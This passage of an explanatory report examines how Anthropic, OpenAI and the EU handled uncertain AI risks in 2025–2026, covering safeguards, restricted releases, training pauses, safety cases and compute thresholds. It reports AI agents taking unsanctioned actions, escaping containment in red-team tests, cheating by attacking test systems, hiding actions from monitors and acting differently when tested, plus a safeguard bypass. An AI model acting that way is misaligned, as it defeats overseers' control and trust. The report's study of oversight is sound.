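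Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped somewhat, but the data were also compatible with AI slightly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

### Why the trial did not settle the question

The trial found no significant effect on its main outcome, so it could not confirm that the hold was needed. It also had too little statistical power to justify lifting the hold. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. In the earlier break-even example, a study that detected 40%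 of dangers was too weak to end a hold by itself.

The combined estimate is more reassuring. Its upper limit of 2.62 is below 2.8, the uplift that Anthropic considered acceptable, so it could have been cited in a case for lifting ASL-3 from Opus 4. But Anthropic's figure was for AI's total effect on an attack, and the trial measured its effect on only one laboratory task. If AI doubled the chance of making a workable plan and also made success in the laboratory 1.5 times as likely, the total uplift would be 3, which is above Anthropic's limit even though neither part is.

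It is also unclear which way the trial's conditions bias the result. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real amateur would have to obtain, and they simplified some of the work. But an attacker could spend more than eight weeks and might be better at getting useful answers from a model. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants could also choose among many models, so the trial did not test Opus 4 alone.

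Timing was another problem. Participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 before the trial finished, and the results came out in February 2026, nine months after the release of Opus 4.

### Were the holds revisited?

Both companies kept testing, but they soon had newer models to test. Anthropic released Opus 4.1, an updated version of Opus 4, in August 2025. Its system card (the report that accompanies a new model) lists biology tests for ruling out ASL-4, followed by "additional" ASL-3 tests. Another Anthropic system card describes a virology trial and expert testing aimed at ASL-4. Anthropic was now focused on whether its models needed even stronger safeguards.

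OpenAI's hold followed a similar course. In August 2025 the company gave the High rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5, its next major model, again saying that it lacked definitive evidence and had chosen to be cautious.

In February 2026 Anthropic said it could no longer make a strong argument that the biological risk from its models was low, because they now passed most of the tests it could run quickly. But passing those tests was not enough for a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported the trial with 153 novices in the hope of getting better evidence, but found those results ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

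The hold on Opus 4 led to further research, but nine months later Anthropic still described the general question as unresolved. Anthropic was using ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models and said it had been improving them since May 2025.

Rapid AI development makes this kind of hold harder to lift than the others. Marijuana was much the same plant when Robert Bonner assessed it in 1992 as when Egeberg wrote his letter, and NIH could relax its rules for *E. coli* K-12 knowing that the test results would still apply the following year. A study of an AI model, however, mostly concerns a product that the company is about to replace. If the study finds the model dangerous, its stronger successors are probably dangerous too, but they may be dangerous even if the study finds the model safe. New evidence can therefore strengthen the case for keeping the safeguards on future models much more easily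 than it can weaken it.

A faster trial would help only up to a point, because eight weeks was already too short for most of the novices. A trial with fewer participants would be even less likely to detect a real effect. Researchers could instead run the same trial on each generation of models and measure how much each one helps. This would show whether better scores on knowledge tests lead to more success in the laboratory, though it would not clear the newest model. If higher scores did not lead to more success, companies would have a reason to give those tests less weight.

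### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

The safeguards have two drawbacks for ordinary users. Running the classifiers takes extra computing power, which Anthropic described in May 2025 as a "moderate" addition, and the classifiers sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic called such mistakes inevitable but expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic, and it said it had reduced them considerably before the launch. Its announcement gave no figure for either drawback.

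Scientists who study dangerous microbes are the most likely to lose out, because their questions can look like those of someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic offered vetted organizations exemptions from some of the classifiers. To qualify, an organization needed an established relationship with the company, basic security and a record of following Anthropic's rules. A large drug company could probably meet these conditions more easily than a student or a small laboratory.

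The safeguards still appear to place only a small burden on most users. If so, the break-even probability is low, and keeping the safeguards can be reasonable even when the chance of danger is modest. Anthropic said in 2026 that the burden of implementing ASL-3 on its operations had been reasonable. A small burden also gives the company and its customers little reason to press for a decision about whether the safeguards are necessary. Outsiders can't tell how much harm that indecision does without figures on how many legitimate requests the classifiers block.

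### Softened commitments and the 2026 policy

When Anthropic released Opus 4, critics pointed out that the company had not kept a promise it made in 2023. It had said it would define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of the next threshold, by the time it reached ASL-3. Its May 2025 policy described the abilities that would require ASL-4 but did not include those detailed tests.

Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It also denied that it could change its commitments at any time. Its board had to approve changes, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company created to help hold it accountable.

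The reply shows that Anthropic had changed the rule months before it released Opus 4. But it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the original promise was meant to make the company prepare for the next level before it needed to. The approval process was also internal, and nobody outside the company could enforce the policy. Anthropic decided both what the ASL-3 standard meant and whether it had met it.

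Anthropic made a larger revision on 24 February 2026, separating the safeguards it would adopt regardless of what other companies did from a more ambitious set it recommended for the whole industry. It also promised a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals, which it described as non-binding.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results had made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act, and the political climate in the United States had become less favourable to regulation. One company might also be unable to achieve the safeguards for higher levels alone. For example, Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable government hackers was not currently possible.

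Anthropic applied the next level of safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. That rule is easy to accept if the safeguards are practical, but if they are impossible, it would stop a company from releasing a model, possibly for years, without anyone having shown that the model is dangerous. Anthropic could have accepted that consequence or defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet. It said that the second option would have undermined the purpose of the policy, and chose to revise its commitments.

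Anthropic's reasons are plausible, but the revision also favours the company. A firm that competes to release better models benefits from having fewer binding conditions on them, and difficult safeguards are most valuable if the risk turns out to be real. Publishing an ambitious standard for the industry may help governments write laws, but it doesn't restrict Anthropic if governments never pass them.

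The new policy does improve the review process. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models can do, how people might misuse them and how well the safeguards work. Opus 4's release condition had no such timetable. In some circumstances, outside experts must also review the report with access to most or all of the confidential material, though Anthropic said in February 2026 that this requirement did not yet apply to its current models.

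## Restricted release and paused training of AI models in 2026

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI responded to uncertainty about biological weapons by adding safeguards to models they kept selling. In 2026 both companies withheld some models from most customers, and OpenAI also stopped some of its training. These holds mainly concerned cyberattacks, either by people using a model or by a model acting without permission.

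### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to put on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

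Anthropic was fairly sure this model was dangerous, whereas it had not known whether Claude Opus 4 was. This time it lacked evidence about safeguards. It said it eventually wanted everyone to have access to models of this class, but first needed better ways to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model. Better containment had also been enough to end the recombinant DNA moratorium.

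In the meantime Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

The restriction was also meant to give defenders a head start, because Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including less careful ones, to reach similar abilities before long. Attackers can't use flaws that defenders have already repaired. In the break-even rule, these repairs lower *H*, the harm from permitting a dangerous technology, so waiting can be worthwhile even if no study changes the estimated chance of danger.

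A head start helps only if repairs keep up with discoveries. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), but finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. That day Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations, provided they met its security requirements.

A week later, and nine weeks after the original announcement, Anthropic released a newer model of the same class in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a request had to look clearly safe to get through. In the month before the launch, the company had also doubled the number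 of staff working on the problem. Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic met its own condition quickly, by doing the work it had said was necessary. But it had never said how many dangerous requests the safeguards had to block, and it decided for itself when they were good enough.

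In late November, Mythos 5.2 was still available only to vetted organizations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes it as the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. Security professionals had been able to apply for one of three levels of access since 6 October. As with marijuana after April 2026, the restriction depended on who was using the product.

The underlying cybersecurity ability had also become less exceptional. On the CyScenarioBench cybersecurity test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. A hold on one model's abilities would have made little sense once a model outside the restricted Mythos line could match them. Anthropic still restricted who could use such abilities without the usual safeguards.

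Vetting customers doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its own, however, even when the user is trustworthy. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them.

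### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

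In practice, this was a hold pending evidence, because the government acted on an early report and restored access after further tests. But its legal basis and the terms for ending it were unclear to many people outside the talks. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that House members from both parties had demanded the legal justification, and that ten days into the suspension nobody had announced a date for restoring access.

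Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried on the exploit could write the same demonstration. If attackers can get the same help from a model already on sale, suspending a newer one does little to stop them.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days.

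Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models, to tell it quickly about serious ways around the safeguards, and to provide computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. It is therefore hard to tell how much the tests and the bargaining each contributed to ending the hold. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right, the government could have lifted the suspension without a new classifier.

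The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic and several other companies began drafting one, which would score a bypass on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first point. A scale like this could stop a government from suspending a model over a minor problem and make a company's reassurances easier to challenge.

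### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's next flagship model, Astra, was still in development in August 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two danger levels. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

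OpenAI halted internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Other work could continue in isolated environments monitored for risky actions. The hold covered development as well as release because OpenAI's rules require safeguards at the Critical level even if the company has no plans to sell the model. As with Opus 4, the stricter rules applied even though it was uncertain whether the model required them.

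OpenAI resolved the doubt within 25 days, concluding in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected web browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

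Anthropic had been unable for months to reach a comparable conclusion about biological weapons. Computer attacks are much easier to test, because an attack on a test system either works or fails, and testers don't first have to learn laboratory skills such as growing cells. A hold pending evidence can be short when the evidence is easy to gather.

### Why OpenAI released a model it considered Critical

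The tests had confirmed the concern, yet OpenAI released Astra days later. It argued that the Critical level determines which safeguards a model needs, so a model of any capability can be released if its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

OpenAI said it had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. It trained the model to refuse to help with attacks, added classifiers, and monitored high-risk accounts more closely. It also kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. To guard against harmful actions by Astra itself, OpenAI trained the model to respect restrictions and added monitors that could stop it.

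The simple break-even rule needs adjusting here, because it assumes that a dangerous technology brings no benefit, and Astra can help defenders as well as attackers. Suppose a model is certainly dangerous, would cause yearly harm *H* without safeguards, and would bring yearly benefit *B*. If the safeguards prevent a share *s* of the harm without reducing the benefit, releasing the model is worthwhile when

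*B* > (1 − *s*)*H*

With the earlier figures of *H* = 100 and *B* = 5, the safeguards must prevent more than 95% of the harm, or more than 99.5% if *H* is 1,000. OpenAI's argument is valid in principle, but whether it holds for Astra depends on how much harm the model could do and how much of that harm the safeguards prevent. OpenAI estimated neither in its September announcement, and said only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

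It did report that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got through. At that rate, an attacker who made eight independent attempts would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once, though real attempts are not independent. OpenAI therefore couldn't rely on refusals alone. The classifiers and account monitoring should catch some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

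To test for the second danger, OpenAI gave each model very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated its original working environment, and Astra never did. Astra's result is more reassuring the more tests there were. If it made no attempts in 20 tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 14%, but if it made none in 300, the rate is probably below 1%. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test, and OpenAI later recommended that developers track whether models do so.

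Limiting the strongest functions to a few testers was probably the easiest part of the decision to defend. Security professionals are the most likely to benefit from those functions, and a company can vet them, so the restriction should reduce the harm more than the benefit. But it also inconvenienced other defenders, as OpenAI acknowledged when it said the safeguards would initially cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

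OpenAI's own leaders made the decision. OpenAI says that under its framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The company had said in August that government agencies and selected safety organizations would also test Astra's abilities, but its rules did not require their approval for the release.

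### The training pauses

OpenAI also paused training in the summer and again in September, after its AI agents accessed outside systems without permission. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. This stage can be risky because a capable model may have access to tools and networks before anyone knows how well it behaves.

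| What OpenAI paused | Length of the pause | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | From July | OpenAI restarted tasks one by one under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Resumed |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
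| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still paused on 1 September | No restart date given |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days in September | Resumed on 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From September | Still held back on 18 November |

OpenAI announced the summer pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Before starting its largest run, it planned to carry out smaller training runs and tests to see how the model behaved, check that the safeguards worked, and gather more evidence that the model would act as intended. This was more specific than Anthropic's plan for reviewing the Opus 4 safeguards but, like that plan, had no deadline or required result.

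OpenAI restarted the run ten days later and said it had put new safety and security requirements in place for the training environment. At about the same time, it published encouraging results on Astra's behaviour, but it did not explain how those results, or any from the smaller training runs, had contributed to the decision. Outsiders therefore could not check whether OpenAI had met the original condition.

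For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the requirements included stronger isolation from the internet and monitoring of all reinforcement learning that used tools. If the monitors detected a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

About three weeks after the largest run restarted, another incident led to the September pause. The incident showed that meeting the August requirements hadn't made all of OpenAI's training secure. It doesn't prove that OpenAI lifted the first hold too early, because it may have involved a different part of the company's systems. OpenAI was willing to pause again, a step the DEA has rarely had to consider after releasing a drug.

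This time OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of its own AI agents try to break out. The agents escaped in several ways, and the company repaired the weaknesses before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The escapes made the test more informative, as the injections of viral DNA had done for the polyoma tests, because if no agent had escaped, it might only have meant that the agents weren't trying hard enough.

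OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that are harder to exploit may remain, and the next model may find an escape that its predecessors missed. OpenAI has since continued these tests and now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

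In the same post, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. This hold seems to have lasted much longer than the training pauses. This may be because a company can fix a faulty network in days, whereas changing how a model behaves may take more training and another round of tests.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models, the first stage of their training, by six weeks. The company said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on coverage by TechCrunch. Without a stated trigger for the delay or a condition for ending it, it is difficult to tell whether this was a hold pending evidence.

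### Did outsiders verify the fixes?

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. The 22-day delay was twice as long as the pause itself, and the announcement came too late to help anyone outside the company question the decision before it took effect.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in 2026 and published findings on 22 October. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

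The review shows that outsiders can find problems a company has missed. Giving them access also seems to have been practical, even though the systems were secret. A second visit to check the repairs would have been a natural condition for restarting, but OpenAI decided to restart without one. As far as the public record shows, no outsider had confirmed by early December that OpenAI had met its conditions for either restart.

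### Safety cases as a release condition

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed a more formal way to decide whether training should continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

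Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and OpenAI cited aviation and nuclear power as models. In AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

In a safety case, a company has to list its security measures, explain why they are enough for a particular model, and give evidence for each step of the argument. For example, the company might argue that a model can't cause serious harm during training because it can't reach the internet, and that monitors would stop it if it did. The company would need to support the first claim with evidence from attempted escapes and the second with tests of the monitors. If someone later finds a way out, reviewers can see which part of the argument failed.

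Requiring a safety case also shifts the burden of proof. Training normally continues unless somebody finds a reason to stop it, but under the proposal the developer must make a good enough argument for continuing.

The reviewers would be senior managers, each able to veto the run. They would include a research manager, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's Chinese technology news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run would answer in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incidents. If staff failed to acknowledge a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically. That would improve on the August procedure, which relied on people to stop the run.

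Several vetoes are safer than one if the reviewers think independently. Suppose three managers act as reviewers, and each has a 60% chance of noticing a fatal flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it only 6.4% of the time. But they work for the same company, read the same evidence and may all want the next model to succeed, so the real chance of a miss would probably be higher. An outside reviewer would add more protection than a fourth manager.

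The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and unexpected abilities make it hard to argue for the safety of AI as rigorously as for that of an aircraft. The difficulty is real, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a new AI model might misbehave, while an engineer can usually say which parts of an aircraft might fail.

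By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. How much this restrains the company will depend on what its managers accept as a good argument. If they approve every case, the requirement will add paperwork without making the models safer. Outsiders could judge the managers' standard if OpenAI published the cases, or at least the reasons for rejecting some of them.

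### Too cautious or too brief?

Not all developers agreed that pauses were needed. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its summer pause, Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies might now release models on different timetables while both prepared to go public.

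The pauses delayed research and added expense. OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimated that monitoring models added about 20% to the computing power needed to run them. It also delayed some legitimate research, although it moved safety work to the new systems first. If good safeguards can make training safe enough, stopping it entirely causes these delays and expenses for little benefit.

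This is a good argument against an indefinite pause but a weaker one against a short pause. A company can't rely on safeguards until they exist and work. OpenAI used its pauses to install and repair them, and the agents that broke out in September showed that some existing safeguards were inadequate. Two weeks without training is a fairly small loss in exchange for finding that out in a controlled test.

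Others doubted that the pauses were long enough. Axios suggested that a temporary pause might not be enough, and quoted Dan Shipper, who runs the software and media company Every, as saying that OpenAI's researchers had found the problem more widespread and long-standing than they first thought. The September incident gave this criticism some support. But the length of a pause matters less than what happens during it. OpenAI learned more in 11 days, when it tested its defences, than it would have in six months without testing them.

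Letting a company decide when the evidence is good enough to end its own delay is harder to defend. Each extra week is expensive, and competitors may be training new models in the meantime, so even an honest manager may find it easier to accept a reassuring result. Marijuana had the opposite problem, because the people who wanted it released had to satisfy an agency that lost little by refusing.

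OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common rules. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

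If every company had to meet the same condition, a cautious one would lose less by waiting. But the companies would first have to agree on how to measure progress. OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. According to InfoCom, OpenAI didn't specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

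## The European Union's compute presumption for AI models

The European Union already has a milder rule than the industry-wide limits OpenAI proposed. The rule has a named enforcer and applies the same measure to every company's models. The EU's AI Act automatically places any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in its strictest class for such models, and the developer can argue afterwards that the model doesn't belong there.

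The Act calls this class "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. They can release a model without prior approval, so the rule imposes conditions but doesn't keep the product off the market. A developer that ignores these duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also ask the developer to recall the model.

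A model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The law uses computing power as a proxy, presuming that a model above 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026.

### Estimating a model's training compute

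A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as addition or multiplication, in the format computers use for numbers with decimal points. The threshold is ten trillion trillion FLOPs in total over a model's training.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating the total for many large language models:

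*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*C* is the training compute, *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

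6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

or 3.6 times the threshold. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) rounds the figure to 4 × 10²⁵, and the Austrian regulator puts it at 3.8 × 10²⁵, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article. On the formula, the model crossed the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, a little more than a quarter of the way through its training.

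Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by their speed, running time and average rate of use. Either way, the Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A company that honestly estimates 9 × 10²⁴ could therefore treat its model as below the threshold even if the true figure is 1.17 × 10²⁵.

The total includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private artificial training data, even data the developer throws away. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments. When a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model, a technique called distillation, the total also excludes the compute used to train the parent. A distilled model can therefore have much of its parent's ability even though only a fraction of the compute behind it is counted.

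### The procedure and the burden of proof

The burden of proof changes sides depending on how a model entered the class:

| Step | Who must make the case | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption above 10²⁵ operations | Nobody, since the figure is enough | The model is in the class |
| Rebuttal by the developer | The developer | The model stays in the class |
| Designation of a model below the threshold | The Commission | The model stays out |
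| Reassessment of a designated model | The developer, with new reasons | The model stays in the class |

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and some will therefore have to notify it before the model exists.

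With the notification, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Developers can support this with benchmark scores, or with forecasts if they haven't finished training. The Commission says the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and it will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold.

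A developer must still meet the duties while the Commission considers its argument against the presumption. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it notifies the developer. If the Commission plans to reject the argument, the developer can first see a draft of the decision and respond. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which sets out the procedure, gives no deadline for the decision.

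Article 52 lets developers present arguments with the notification, which may be due before anyone can test the model. A developer would then have to persuade the Commission with a forecast that an expensive new model will not be very capable. Test results would be much better evidence, but the article provides no later opportunity to use them if the model entered the class through the presumption, because the right to ask for reassessment covers only models that the Commission has designated.

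A developer could also concede that its model is highly capable but deny that it presents systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the Act treats these as separate requirements, so high-impact capabilities alone should not put a model in the class. The Commission's guidelines allow this kind of argument but rule out its most obvious version, that the developer's safeguards have removed the risk. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the grounds that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. That argument would not get a model out of the EU's class. Ruling it out makes sense because a developer whose model left the class would no longer have a legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and so would have less reason to maintain the safeguards.

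If the facts change substantially after the Commission accepts a developer's argument, the developer must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as part of the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models the presumption is meant to cover. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes designating ESM3, a model that designs proteins. ESM3's developers used about 10²⁴ operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold, but the Act's criteria for designation include the types of data a model handles and mention biological sequences.

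A developer can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after a designation, and only if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps it in the class, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. This is more than marijuana's Schedule I status offers, but it doesn't guarantee a review, because the Commission must take the request into account but may decide not to reassess the model.

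### Practice to December 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for another year. Developers of models already on the EU market have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Neither the list nor a count of notifications appears to have been public by early December 2026. There appears to be no public record of a developer trying to rebut the presumption, though some may have done so in confidence. Developers also have a commercial reason not to try, because they would have to tell a regulator that their model is not among the most capable while wanting customers and investors to believe that it is. The leading developers may also gain little from leaving the class, since they already test their models under their own capability thresholds.

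The Commission has concentrated on how developers meet their duties. On 29 August 2026, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety, security and outside evaluations (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

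Uuk also describes an open letter in which three campaign groups and their supporters complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Relying on self-declaration is a weakness in a rule with a numerical threshold, because the developer holds the records needed to calculate the number.

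The threshold has not changed. The Commission can amend it by a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers given to it by the legislators. The European Parliament or national governments can block such an act. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. Like the trade-law duty to review provisional measures within a reasonable time, this duty has no fixed deadline.

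Pressure to change the threshold began before the duties applied. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief national governments that September.

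An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed its priorities for the year. These included a review of the threshold, according to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But the Commission gave lower priority to work on the criteria for designating models (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026)). In April it still had not committed to changing the threshold (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026)). A package of amendments to the AI Act took effect in July and left the threshold at 10²⁵.

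The number of models above the threshold has grown. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that, as of July 2024, Inflection-2 was the only model on the EU market officially reported by its developer to be above the threshold, although researchers estimated that GPT-4 and a few others had also crossed it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were likely to cross it in the coming months.

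### Is compute a good proxy for capability?

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* includes the stronger objection that thresholds such as 10²⁵ are arbitrary and have no scientific grounding. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

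One problem is that developers can improve a model without using much more training compute. They can fine-tune an existing model with less than 1% of the compute used to train it. They can also let a finished model run longer on each question, which takes no extra training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews several governments' thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to this later use of compute.

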